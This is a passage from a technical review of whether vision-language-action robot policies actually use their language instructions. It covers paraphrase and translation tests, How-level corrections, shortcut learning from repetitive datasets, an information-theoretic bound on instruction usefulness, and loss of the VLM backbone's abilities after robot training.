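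The tasks the robot completed are more direct evidence of wrong choices than its gripper paths. After each attempt, the researchers checked which of the ten tasks the robot had completed. It had completed a different task from the one requested in 82% of the failures with Greek instructions and in none of the failures with English instructions. When the Greek instruction was to put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet, the robot put the bowl there eight times. These figures come from a single training run, and success in Greek varied by more than 30 points between training runs.

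### Does an instruction work as a label?

A policy that ignores an instruction's meaning can still react to its wording if, as suggested earlier, it treats the instruction as a label for a memorised task. Rewording can then make the label unrecognisable. This matters in LIBERO-Goal, where several tasks share a scene, but much less in scenes with only one trained task, because the robot doesn't need a label to select it.

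If this is right, rewording should lower success mainly when it makes the label harder to recognise, for example by using an unfamiliar name, whether or not it changes the meaning. The evidence broadly supports this. The contradictory instructions described earlier, such as "under the cabinet" for "on the cabinet", usually lowered success at the original LIBERO-Goal tasks only slightly. In LIBERO-Para, replacing the object's name with synonyms lowered average success to about 71%, with the action phrase unchanged. The two tests used different sets of policies, so the comparison is only rough.

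Sensitivity to wording should also be greatest for memorised tasks. Watts and Cui found that convoluted phrasing cut π0.5's success from 97% to 47% on tasks in its fine-tuning data. On tasks outside its training, it scored 52% with the standard wording, 50% with natural rewordings and 48% with convoluted ones. It cannot have memorised labels for these tasks, so when it succeeded, it either inferred the task from the scene or has a more general grasp of language that tolerates rewording. Giving it a different valid instruction in the same scenes would help distinguish these explanations.

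π0.5 succeeded in 100% of trials with "fire up the stove" but 6% with "turn on the stove", the exact wording of a LIBERO-Goal task. It averages about 98% on that suite, which would be impossible if it scored 6% on any of the ten tasks, so this result presumably comes from another scene. The familiar sentence may have triggered the movement π0.5 learned in the LIBERO-Goal scene, just as a robot told to fetch the milk reaches for the milk's old position. Watts and Cui do not settle on a cause.

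The policy must be using something that the VLM computes from the sentence as the label, rather than the exact words. Most policies in LIBERO-Para succeeded with well over half of the paraphrases, and the best Qwen3-VL policy handled Chinese almost as well as English. π0 scored 39 points higher with "pepsi" than with "soda", although "pepsi" was not in its training data. Chen, Li and colleagues plotted the activations in a middle layer and found that English and Chinese versions of an instruction lie close together in a Qwen3-VL policy, with the other languages farther away. In π0.5, every other language lies far from English. A policy may therefore perform a trained task when the new sentence's activations fall near those of that task's instruction.

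Dong and colleagues have some causal evidence for this. While the robot was following a translated instruction, they shifted the policy's activations at the most language-sensitive steps towards similar activations recorded with English instructions. This raised π0.5's average success from 55–61% to 80–82%. To produce that average, success on the Goal suite must have risen from about 14% to nearly 30%, even if the other three suites recovered completely. So the correction probably helped the robot choose among tasks, as well as restoring movements that unfamiliar text had disrupted.

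A policy that understands synonyms would also produce nearby activations, so they can't show whether it uses labels or meanings. New combinations of familiar words are a better test, and π0.5 never succeeded when Hou and Zhao changed only the destination. This suggests that it uses labels, at least in scenes with narrow training. Reliance on labels does not explain why a capital letter in "Pepsi" matters so much.

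## Can robots follow instructions about how to do a task?

Nearly all the instructions in the tests so far name a task, but people also tell each other how to do one. Park and colleagues distinguish What-level instructions, such as "put the carrot on the plate," from How-level instructions, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end." A How-level instruction can specify the path or where to grip, or include something about the scene that the cameras don't show. If robots could follow such instructions, people could correct them in words instead of recording new demonstrations.

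Park and colleagues express the value of an accurate How-level instruction as

I(A*; L_how | O, L_what) > 0

Here A* is an action that accomplishes the task, O is the camera images, and L_what and L_how are the parts of the instruction that give the task and the advice on how to do it. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing narrows down another. The inequality means that good advice helps identify a successful action even when the images and the task are already known. A policy that uses the advice should therefore succeed more often with it, or at least as often.

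### Advice after a failed attempt

To test this, Park and colleagues collected failed trials from five policies on the four standard SimplerEnv tasks. Three were general-purpose policies, including π0, and two, InstructVLA and LangForce, were designed to follow instructions better. The researchers gave the VLM Gemini 3.1 Pro a video of each failed trial, and it wrote a correction of one or two sentences. One correction was to move the gripper further right, in line with the spoon's handle, before closing it. The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand and found that 44 identified the real cause of the failure.

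They then reran each failed trial from the same starting position in several ways. One rerun changed only the random seed, which affects the policy's movements. Another kept the original seed and added the correction to the instruction. A third added an inverted correction, which reversed everything the correction called for, such as moving the gripper left instead of right. A fourth added a neutral sentence telling the robot to follow the instruction and succeed. The table gives the percentage of failed trials that succeeded when rerun.

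| Policies | Failed trials | New seed | Correction | Inverted correction | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general policies | 390 | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 26.2 |
| InstructVLA and LangForce | 294 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 11.2 |

The general policies recovered less than half as often with a correction as with a new seed, and barely more often than with an inverted correction, which pointed the wrong way. The other two policies recovered twice as often with the correction as with the inverted one, but this was only about 20 trials versus 10, and the difference was not statistically significant for either policy.

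Something in the content of the corrections disrupted the policies. When the researchers combined the corrections with the new seed, the five policies together recovered 10.8% of failures, compared with 20.9% for the new seed alone, so the different seeds don't explain the result. The extra length of the instruction doesn't explain it either, because the neutral sentence did about as well as a new seed. Park and colleagues conclude that the policies treat How-level instructions as noise.

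The robot received the correction at the start of the trial even if the mistake came later, so timing could be another problem. But corrections also did worse than a new seed when the critical stage began at the first step, as it did in nearly half of the failures.

### Advice during the task

Park and colleagues also used a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to advise the robot as it worked. It processed the camera images every eight steps, up to 30 times in a trial. In one version, it gave advice only when it detected a problem. This changed the policies' success rates by −4.2 to +2.1 points, which is little more than chance variation. In the other version, it described the next movement every time, which lowered average success from 69.4% to 56.5% for the general policies and from 62.8% to 45.8% for InstructVLA and LangForce.

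Some of this advice was probably wrong, and the researchers did not measure how much. But bad advice is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, because policies with different training later performed much better with the same adviser.

### One sentence for a whole demonstration

The researchers suspect that the training data causes the problem. A typical robot dataset pairs one sentence with a whole demonstration. The sentence stays "put the spoon on the towel" while the robot approaches the spoon, closes its gripper, lifts and moves sideways. A policy can learn from this which task the sentence refers to, but it has little reason to learn how words relate to motion. The datasets' instructions also lack variety.

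To test this explanation, Park and colleagues kept the demonstrations in BridgeData V2 and changed only the text. They used existing annotations of the robot's movements to divide 43,771 demonstrations into segments, and had a language model write a sentence for each segment. One sentence begins "Move down over the spoon in the basket". They trained the five kinds of policy with these sentences added to the usual instruction, and a control version of each with only the usual instruction.

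They also needed a more direct measure than task success, because a robot can follow a correction and still drop the carrot. They compared the gripper's path under each correction with its path under the opposite correction. For example, the gripper should on average be further left when the correction is "left" than when it is "right". A policy that ignored the words would pass this test about half the time.

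| Measure (average over five policies, %) | Usual instructions only | With segment sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper shifts in the commanded direction | 52.7 | 84.4 |
| Task success without advice | 50.9 | 52.8 |
| Task success with constant advice | 37.8 | 50.8 |
| Failures recovered with a new seed | 13.1 | 14.4 |
| Failures recovered with a correction | 5.9 | 12.1 |
| Failures recovered with an inverted correction | 3.8 | 9.6 |
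| Failures recovered with a neutral sentence | 6.3 | 11.8 |

The change in direction-following was large and appeared in all five policies. This is strong evidence that ordinary training data leaves policies unable to use even simple words about movement, and that they can learn to use them from the same recordings. The typical gap between the two paths was only 1.7 centimetres, and in 62% of trials it exceeded one centimetre in every direction the correction mentioned.

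Task success improved much less consistently. Constant advice now did far less harm. It raised the success of three policies by one to four points but still lowered π0's by ten. Corrections recovered about twice as many failures as before, but so did the neutral sentence, which contains no advice, so much of that gain probably came from the policies getting used to longer instructions. That explanation does not apply to the direction test, because both instructions there had an extra sentence.

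The experiment also does not show whether the new sentences helped because they change during a demonstration or because they describe movements. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these effects. A single, more detailed sentence per demonstration might have worked as well.

### Tasks that require the advice

A robot can often complete the standard SimplerEnv tasks without any advice, so Park and colleagues built SIMPLER-IN, in which the advice contains something the robot cannot see or could not guess. It has three tasks with 24 trials each:

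- **Path.** The robot must put a carrot on a plate, but invisible panels block some of the routes. The instruction says which side is open.
- **Grasp.** The robot must hold the carrot by its green end or its orange end, as instructed.
- **Place.** The robot must put a spoon on the near or far half of a towel.

A scripted controller can solve all of the tasks. The researchers report how often the robot completed the basic task and, among those successes, how often it also obeyed the How-level instruction.

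On Path, the five original policies, the five controls and the five policies trained on segment sentences completed the basic task 52 times between them, and the gripper passed over a panel every time. Path is a harder test than a choice between two sides because one panel is always between the carrot and the plate, so a robot that carries the carrot straight to the plate disobeys whichever side it came from. To obey, the policies would have had to go around a panel they couldn't see.

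Grasp and Place are simpler choices, and a policy has a 50% chance of obeying by accident. The policies trained on segment sentences obeyed in 35% of their successes on Grasp and 44% on Place, no better than the others. Their training explains much of this. About 84% of the new sentences mention a direction of movement, but only about ten of the 272,662 (0.004%) identify part of an object by its colour. Learning what "left" and "down" mean for the gripper did not help the policies with "the green end".

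Policies do better when the training demonstrations cover the kind of instruction used in the test. *RoboInF* has eight simulated tasks, each with 6 to 12 different instructions for the same starting scene and a demonstration of each instruction. After training on this data, π0.5 completed the task in 79.3% of test trials and followed every part of the instruction in 52.4%. OpenWAM, a world-action model, completed the task in 70.0% and followed every part of the instruction in 34.0%.

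The averages hide big differences between tasks. When the instruction gave the order in which to sort blocks, π0.5 obeyed in 97.2% of trials, although a policy that ignored the order could have gotten it right in only about one in six. When it had to carry an object past a divider by a particular route, it always delivered the object but fully obeyed the instruction in only 45.6% of trials. In the bottle-shaking task, it put the bottle in the right place in 99.0% of trials but met the shaking requirements in only 1.9%. That task accounts for nearly half of the gap between completing tasks and obeying instructions, but it may be weak evidence about language following, because a policy that sees only the current images has no obvious way to count shakes.

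Tests on real robots give similar evidence. In *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot's policy on a mixture of ordinary instructions and descriptions averaging 97 words, which cover details such as the arm used and the direction of approach. They then gave the robot opposite instructions in nearly identical scenes and scored how much of each task it completed, out of 100. An equal mixture raised the score from 60 with ordinary instructions alone to 78 for approaching from above or from the side, and from 76 to 86 for rotating clockwise or anticlockwise. The score for choosing the left or right arm rose only from 60 to 64.

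These scores reflect both whether the robot follows the instruction and how well it can do the task. The mixture also raised the score for clearing a table, which doesn't test How-level instructions, from 72 to 84. The detailed descriptions accompanied a selected subset of the recordings, so the policy may have seen better examples as well as better text. The score rose only from 0 to 10 on a new combination, in which the robot had to use its left hand to put something in the right-hand bowl.

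### When the sentence and the image disagree

Sentences that describe each segment of a task make words about movement more useful in training, but the image may still predict the movement better. *LA4VLA* tests whether the sentence or the image determines the robot's action. It trains a small policy on short movements with matching sentences, such as "lower the object downward toward the target". It then changes the image but keeps the sentence and the robot's joint readings fixed, with 100 cases for each condition.

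| Image given to the policy | Movement ends on the commanded side |
|---|---|
| The original image | 98% |
| None | 63% |
| Another image from the same scene | 66% |
| An image from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% |

The policy could have scored 98% from the image alone, so the score doesn't show that it follows instructions. When given an image from the opposite movement, the policy went the wrong way about two-thirds of the time. This condition is the most informative, because removing the image or blanking the instruction also gives the policy an unfamiliar input.

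This result may not conflict with the 84% that Park and colleagues measured after similar training, because the two tests differ. Park and colleagues kept the image the same and found that changing the words shifted the gripper by a centimetre or two. In *LA4VLA*, the image and the sentence indicate opposite movements. A policy could pass the first test and fail the second if the image mostly determines the movement and the words adjust it.

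*LA4VLA* tries to remedy this by withholding images during the first stage of training. The data for this stage came from 9,560 recordings in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. A VLM proposed how to split the recordings into short movements and wrote a sentence for each, and people discarded the poor ones, leaving 33,116 movements. The policy had to predict each movement from only the sentence and the joint readings, which it could not do well without using the words. Ordinary fine-tuning with images followed.

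After the first round, 99% of movements ended on the commanded side. When the team substituted joint readings from an opposite movement, 95% still did. However, they ran this test before the fine-tuning, without images, and on instructions and joint readings from the training data. They did not repeat the conflicting-image test on the finished policy, so it is unknown whether that policy follows the instruction when the image conflicts with it.

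The finished policies did perform better on the team's real-robot tasks with buttons, shelf positions and grid cells. The table gives success rates in per cent, with 20 trials per task.

| Training before fine-tuning | Four buttons | Three shelf positions | Nine grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 15 | 40 |
| Short movements with images | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| Short movements without images | 85 | 65 | 95 |
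| Both kinds mixed | 75 | 85 | 90 |

The 95% on the grid is far above the 11% limit for a robot that ignores the instruction. The comparison between the middle two rows is also fair, since they differ only in whether the policy saw images. The reason for the gain is less clear, because the results do not separate wrong choices from clumsy handling. All three tasks test What-level instructions. The training used sentences about how to move, but the team did not test whether the finished robot could follow one.

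### Systems trained on short commands

Some robots respond reliably to words about movement. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind policy that first takes an image and a task, such as "close the pistachio jar", and writes a phrase such as "move arm forward". It then uses the image, the task and that phrase to output an action. A person can replace the phrase at any moment.

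A program generated the training phrases. At each step of a demonstration, it checked how the arm, gripper and base were moving, dropped the small movements and named the rest in order of size. This produced more than 2,500 phrases. Because each phrase describes what the robot is about to do, it adds information that the image and the task don't provide. Giving the model the correct phrase in place of its own guess reduced the error in its predicted actions by about a quarter. A policy trained this way loses accuracy if it ignores the words, which is seldom true of a policy trained with one sentence per demonstration.

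On eight difficult tasks, RT-H succeeded 40% of the time on its own and nearly always when a person corrected its phrases. After further training on 30 corrected trials per task, it succeeded 63% of the time without help. It also followed some phrases that never appeared in training for the task it was doing, such as moving away from a jar it was supposed to close. Belkhale and colleagues give examples of this but do not report how often it works. When they replaced each phrase with an arbitrary code, performance fell sharply, so the model evidently benefited from words shared across phrases.

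*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses two models to handle freer language. A VLM takes in the images and a request such as "can you make me a vegetarian sandwich?", and about once a second it writes a short command for a version of π0. This policy was trained on segments of one to three seconds with labels such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", along with simple arm movements. When an expert wrote the commands instead of the VLM, π0 carried them out almost flawlessly. Without the VLM, π0 did not react to remarks made during a task, such as "leave the rest". Training π0 directly on the same artificial requests as the VLM did not solve the problem, and the policy often went back to clearing everything off the table.

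Both systems show that words can steer a VLA policy's movements if it is trained on many short commands that match what the robot does next. They are weaker evidence that a policy can follow free-form How-level instructions. RT-H's phrases all come from a small set of movements and directions, and none could express "by the green end". In Hi Robot, the VLM turns the user's sentence into a familiar command, so the policy that moves the arms never has to interpret the sentence itself. Also, many of these commands are What-level instructions for very small tasks.

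A wider set of commands could let the VLM pass on more detail. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) expanded 38,000 task labels from the Bridge robot data into nearly two million commands, including movements, paths for the gripper and points in the image. A VLM could then find the green end of the carrot and tell the robot to grasp at those coordinates, even if the policy had never learned the words "green end".

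*RoboInF* tested this approach by training π0.5 on detailed commands and having Qwen3.8-Flash issue them during the test. The robot fully obeyed the user's instruction in 29.4% of trials, compared with 52.4% when π0.5 received that instruction directly. On a task where the robot had to operate switches as instructed, it completed the task in 94.1% of trials but obeyed the instruction in only 2.9%. *RoboInF* did not measure how often Qwen issued the wrong command, so the fault could lie with Qwen, π0.5 or both.

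## How do robot datasets teach policies to ignore language?

To record robot demonstrations, a person usually sets up a scene and repeats one task in it many times. *Bridge Data* (2021), a dataset recorded in toy kitchens, has 7,200 demonstrations of 71 tasks, or about 100 per task. With this routine, the scene often indicates the task. If every recording that shows a cabinet has the instruction "open the cabinet", a network can learn what to do from the image alone. Lian and colleagues argue that data of this kind leads policies to ignore their instructions, and support the claim with a short argument from information theory.

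### How much an instruction can add

Let a be the action, v the camera image and ℓ the instruction. By Bayes' rule, the policy that best fits the data is

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The first factor is the vision-only prior, the probability of the action given only the image. The fraction is the language term, which measures how many times more probable the instruction becomes once the action is known as well as the image.

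In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share a scene, so the instruction "turn on the stove" has a probability of 1/10 before the robot moves. If a certain movement occurs only in that task, knowing the movement raises the probability to 1. The fraction is then 10, so the movement is ten times as probable given the instruction and the image as it is given the image alone. In a scene with only one task, the instruction already has a probability of 1 and no action can raise it, so the fraction is always 1 and the policy reduces to the vision-only prior.

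Lian and colleagues then derive a limit on how much the instruction can matter. The conditional entropy H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty between two equally likely options. The conditional mutual information I(ℓ; a | v) is the amount by which this uncertainty falls when the action is known too. It works equally in the other direction, as the amount by which the instruction narrows down the action. The two are related by

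I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The inequality holds because the uncertainty being subtracted cannot be negative.

With one task per scene, H(ℓ | v) is 0 bits, so the instruction adds no information to the image. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. It is lower when the tasks are unbalanced. If one of the ten accounts for 91% of the demonstrations and the others for 1% each, it is only 0.7 bits. It also falls during a demonstration, because later images can reveal the task, such as one showing the gripper on the stove's knob.

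H(ℓ | v) is only an upper limit on the mutual information between instruction and action. If ten people describe the same task in ten different ways, H(ℓ | v) is again 3.3 bits, but the mutual information is 0 because the action does not reveal which wording was used. Rewording instructions without adding tasks does not make them more useful for predicting actions.

Two earlier papers made much the same argument. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the same quantity as a simple conceptual model of language following and call the failure "posterior collapse". In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derive the same limit from the assumption that the image almost determines the instruction in most frames.

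### Whether real datasets fit the description

In some simulated datasets, the task can be predicted almost perfectly without the instruction. On RoboTwin, the task classifier trained by Chen and colleagues was right more than 99.9% of the time without any text. By Fano's inequality, that accuracy leaves less than 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the task, even with 50 possible tasks. In every LIBERO suite, the classifier's accuracy closely tracked the success rate of the policy trained without language.

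Walke, Black and colleagues (2023) designed BridgeData V2 so that each environment would offer many feasible tasks and a policy would have to use the task specification. The person recording could perform any task the scene allowed, and changed the objects and camera positions every 50 recordings. Crowd workers described each recording afterwards. Lian and colleagues' account of an operator repeating one task in a fixed scene therefore does not describe this dataset well, although they train on it.

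Pooling datasets from different laboratories can bring the problem back. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, the largest public collection of robot data. The images from different datasets hardly overlap, so the background or camera angle reveals which dataset an image comes from. Suppose two datasets have different viewpoints and different tasks. If each contains one task, the viewpoint identifies the task and the instruction adds no information. If each instead contains four equally likely tasks that share its viewpoints, the instruction adds 2 bits.

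Xing and colleagues report that three policies trained on the collection consistently picked up a Coke can in simulation when told to "put the spoon on the towel." The Coke can task appears only in the RT-1 part of the data. To test the effect of viewpoint on a real robot, they fine-tuned π0 on two tasks, each filmed from a different angle. When they swapped the angles, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, it succeeded in 75%, and they no longer saw it follow the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

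More variety in the training data doesn't help if it is tied to the task. When the number of viewpoints increased from two to ten but each task had its own viewpoints, the success rate of MiniVLA, a small relative of OpenVLA, fell to zero on new combinations of task and viewpoint.

### Training loss with and without instructions

Lian and colleagues report a training loss of 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without them on real recordings from BridgeData V2 and Fractal. They take the small gap as a sign that visual shortcuts can fit even varied data reasonably well.

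The figures are hard to interpret because they are flow-matching errors, not bits. The network predicts the direction from noise to the demonstrated actions, and the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and true directions. Even the best possible policy would have some error, because it cannot determine exactly which noise was mixed in or which of several reasonable movements the person made. Lian and colleagues do not estimate this minimum error. If it were 0.07, the instructions would have removed five-sixths of the avoidable error, but if it were close to zero, they would have removed less than two-fifths.

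The average gap can also be small when the instruction matters a great deal in a few frames. If it mattered in only one frame in ten, an average gap of 0.05 would mean a gap of 0.5 in those frames. *DeRail* (2026) found similar unevenness in a trained policy by changing the instruction while holding the image, the robot's state and the starting noise fixed. Changing the instruction clearly changed the policy's actions early in a trial, but had much less effect once the arm was near the bottle it had to pick up.

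If both networks had been trained as well as possible, any gap would mean the instructions contained information about the actions that the images lacked. In practice, the network without text may just have learned to recognise the tasks more slowly. The network with text may also have used unusual wording to recognise particular recordings, since people labelled the BridgeData V2 recordings one by one. Measuring the loss on recordings kept out of training would help rule that out.

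No gap at all would mean only that the instructions were unnecessary for fitting this data. The policy might still use them.

### What the argument leaves open

When each scene in the training data has one task, a policy that ignores the instruction can fit the data as well as one that uses it, so the data does not favor either. Lian and colleagues make a stronger claim, that this lack of information theoretically prevents a model from learning any dependence on language beyond what the image already captures. That does not follow, because the limit describes the training data and does not rule out a policy that uses the instruction.

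The two policies differ only when an instruction appears with an image it never accompanied in training. The new instruction has a probability of 0 in that scene, whether or not the action is known, so the language term in Bayes' rule becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

Xu and colleagues express the near-tie as an inequality between the lowest achievable losses:

L(with language) ≤ L(vision only) ≤ L(with language) + ε

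Here ε is the upper bound on H(ℓ | v), and the losses are negative log-likelihoods. They then reason that training will arrive at the vision-only policy because it is simpler. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

π0 is a clear counterexample. Although each LIBERO-Object scene has one task, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that π0 responded to a new instruction there, if only by reaching for a remembered place, while OpenVLA-OFT did not. The LIBERO data alone therefore cannot have determined which habit each policy learned.

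### What tips the balance

Whether a policy learns to use language probably depends partly on how easy the alternatives are to learn. Even in LIBERO-Goal, a large enough network could ignore the instruction and memorise which task each training image came from, because no two camera images are identical. Policies use the instruction there anyway, presumably because that is easier than memorising tiny differences between images. In the other suites, recognising the scene may be easier than using the instruction.

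Xing and colleagues similarly suggest that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first and may learn features sooner when those features vary more. In the numerical representations they used, images from different Open X-Embodiment datasets are much farther apart than the instructions are. They support the idea with a mathematical analysis of linear models, which are far simpler than VLA policies. In their LIBERO experiments, policies relied less on the camera angle when the two tasks' viewpoints were closer together. Moving the viewpoints closer does not change the information limit as long as they don't overlap, so the improvement would have to come from the cue being harder to learn.

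#### The backbone and earlier training

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested how much the choice of policy matters. They trained several policies on the same two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each filmed from a different camera angle, then swapped the angles. On RoboTwin, they paired a brown background with placing a block on the left and a white background with placing it on the right, then swapped the backgrounds.

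Each cell below gives the percentage of swapped trials in which the robot attempted the task that went with the visual cue, followed by the percentage in which it completed the instructed task. Both percentages are averages over three training runs.

| Policy | LIBERO, swapped angles | RoboTwin, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 / 10 | 0 / 5 |
| SmolVLA, action expert not pretrained | 17 / 4 | 100 / 0 |
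| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 45 / 4 | 100 / 0 |
| π0 | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| π0.5 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Shortcut rates range from 0% to 100% on the same data, so the data alone does not determine whether a policy takes the shortcut. A policy can also avoid the shortcut and still fail the instructed task. SmolVLA succeeded in 98% of RoboTwin trials with the usual backgrounds but only 5% with swapped ones.

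On RoboTwin, SmolVLA avoided the shortcut only when its action expert had already been trained on other robot data. π0 and π0.5 also had robot pretraining, but they took the shortcut almost every time. The VLM backbone seems to matter too. The SmolVLA variant with PaliGemma, π0's VLM, was the most prone to shortcuts. A variant with Qwen2.5-VL was also prone to them, although that VLM had the best average score on general benchmarks.

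In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute this problem to the action expert's random starting weights. They argue that an untrained action expert learns visual shortcuts and sends back training signals that damage the backbone. For a pick-and-place test, they first trained the action expert on images and actions without text, then trained the whole policy with instructions. Compared with the same design without the first stage, success rose from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects and from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers.

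This is good evidence that the action expert's starting point matters, but it doesn't show what happens when instructions are redundant, because the training data had the robot pick up one of four objects chosen at random, which already made the instruction informative. The result also complicates the idea that a network keeps relying on whatever it learns first, since the first stage taught the action expert to act from vision alone.

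#### Frames and tokens

Both papers by Xu and colleagues also point to an imbalance in the data, since each demonstration contains many images and actions but only one instruction. This imbalance cannot cause the problem by itself, because LIBERO-Goal has it too and policies there depend on the instruction.

Fang and colleagues suggest that the imbalance between language and image tokens may also matter. A typical policy processes dozens of language tokens alongside hundreds or thousands of image tokens, which could leave the text with little influence. But OpenVLA-OFT has a similar imbalance in every LIBERO suite, and it relies on the instruction in Goal while hardly using it in Object.

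In ordinary VLMs, too, the input with more tokens does not always have more influence. Images account for 87.8% of the input tokens in LLaVA-1.5, yet *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (2026) finds that the text receives roughly 10 to 100 times as much attention, which is the weight the network gives to each token when it combines information. *RAVE* (2026) describes the same bias towards text in multimodal models more generally.

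Robot training might reverse that bias, so Gerigk and colleagues tried penalising attention from the action tokens to the image. The penalty raised SmolVLA's success on LIBERO with swapped camera angles from 10% to 67%, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of trials and π0.5 in 79%. Too much attention to the image may therefore be part of the problem in some policies, but reducing it does not solve the problem in all of them. None of these experiments varied only the number of image tokens, so token imbalance remains a weakly supported explanation.

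### How repetitive the instructions are

The language in robot datasets also varies little. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) audited the text of five datasets used for VLA policies and compared it with other robot instructions and with data used to train chatbots and VLMs.

The measures fall into three groups. The first covers repetition and vocabulary, including how far a standard compression program can shrink the text. The second covers meaning, using numerical representations of sentences and counts of which verbs appear with which objects. The third covers grammar, including how often instructions contain a negation, a condition or several steps.

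| Dataset | Different instructions | Share of all instructions | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used for VLA policies** | | | |
| RT-1 | 577 | 0.02% | 49 |
| Bridge | 11,693 | 1.4% | 1,189 |
| TacoPlay | 403 | 0.2% | 74 |
| Language Table | 127,370 | 1.81% | 928 |
| LIBERO | 112 | 1.72% | 79 |
| **Other robot instructions** | | | |
| ALFRED (household tasks) | 126,005 | 79.9% | 2,627 |
| SCOUT (navigation dialogue) | 8,795 | 39.4% | 1,631 |
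| **Used for chatbots and VLMs** | | | |
| OASST2 (written by people) | 39,301 | 93.3% | 35,445 |
| Alpaca (written by a language model) | 52,996 | 99.8% | 18,141 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 261,892 | 71.5% | 15,477 |

In every VLA dataset, fewer than 2% of the instructions have unique wording, mainly because people record the same task many times under the same sentence.

The percentages exaggerate the contrast, however, because the audit seems to count some instructions once per time step instead of once per demonstration. It lists 3.7 million instructions for RT-1, which has about 130,000 demonstrations according to *MemoryVLA* (2025). It lists 864,000 for an early version of Bridge, although the larger BridgeData V2 has 60,096 recordings. If instructions were counted once per demonstration, RT-1's share would still be below 1%, but Bridge's would be at least 19%. LIBERO's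 share needs no correction, because its total of 6,500 matches 130 tasks with 50 demonstrations each.

The vocabulary figures don't depend on how the instructions are counted. ALFRED is a fairer comparison for robot data than a chatbot's data, which covers far more subjects. ALFRED has more than twice as many different words as Bridge and over 50 times as many as RT-1. The results are less uniform for random pairs of instructions. On average, two Bridge instructions share less wording than two from ALFRED or LLaVA-Instruct.

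The audit also found negations and conditions in fewer than 2% of instructions. A policy trained on this data has few chances to learn how "not" or "if" should change its actions.

Repetitive wording alone does not teach a policy to ignore language, though it can help explain why policies struggle with paraphrases. LIBERO-Goal has only ten sentences for 500 demonstrations, yet policies depend on those sentences. Wanna and colleagues examined only the text, so they could not measure how well the images predict the text, and they did not test how the repetition affects trained policies.

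Their counts of verbs and objects bear most directly on the shortcut problem. In the RT-1 dataset, people often pick up the banana but never move it next to something else, although they move other objects this way. A policy that has identified the banana as its target can therefore choose the right action without using the verb.

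## What does robot training do to the language model inside the policy?

Training on predictable data does little to make a policy use its instruction. Robot training may also damage the VLM that interprets the instruction. A network trained on new data can lose earlier abilities that the new data doesn't require, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained two VLMs on robot recordings and tested them during training with questions about images. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in an image, Qwen3-VL scored 88.87% before the robot training and 0.04% afterwards. Its scores on three broader tests also fell steeply. The researchers conclude that learning to predict actions overwrites the features a VLM needs to understand images, which would defeat the purpose of building a robot policy from one.

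### Lost knowledge or lost answers?

The POPE score is too low to measure the model's knowledge. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have been able to recognize objects.

*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests of published policies. The table shows some of the results as percentages. Prismatic is the VLM on which OpenVLA is built, and MolmoAct is a policy trained on image-and-text data as well as robot data.

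| Model | AI2D (diagrams) | MMBench, English | MMBench, Chinese | TextVQA (text in photos) | ChartQA (charts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic | 54.6 | 66.2 | 55.7 | 42.5 | 16.7 |
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 | 43.0 | 0 | 0 |
| MolmoAct | 2.0 | 55.1 | 46.3 | 57.5 | 55.9 |
| π0.5 | 27.0 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 5.1 |

AI2D and MMBench are multiple-choice tests, so guessing would score roughly 25%. OpenVLA's zeros are therefore another sign that its answers were unusable. Robot training trained it to output only action tokens, so it probably answers questions with them too. It scored zero on the English version of MMBench but 43.0% on the Chinese version. Unless the 43.0% is a mistake, the model still had much of its knowledge. MolmoAct reads charts well but scores 2.0% on diagrams, which also looks like a problem with answer format.

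π0.5 is harder to read. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, asked it to describe pictures and got fragments such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot". It still recognised some of what was in the scene but could not put it into a sentence.

A collapse on these tests shows that a policy can no longer answer in text, which a robot doesn't need to do. Instruction following depends on whether the VLM's knowledge still influences the robot's actions, and a text test cannot measure that.

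### Answering with a block

*RoboSemanticBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a robot answer multiple-choice questions by putting the correct block in a grey zone. The instruction contains the question and assigns each option to a block on the table. For example, the question might be 27 minus 17, with 4, 10, 11 and 14 as the options. The questions cover simple arithmetic, school word problems and general knowledge, and each has four or ten options. The layout of the blocks and the assignment of options change from trial to trial, so the scene does not reveal the answer.

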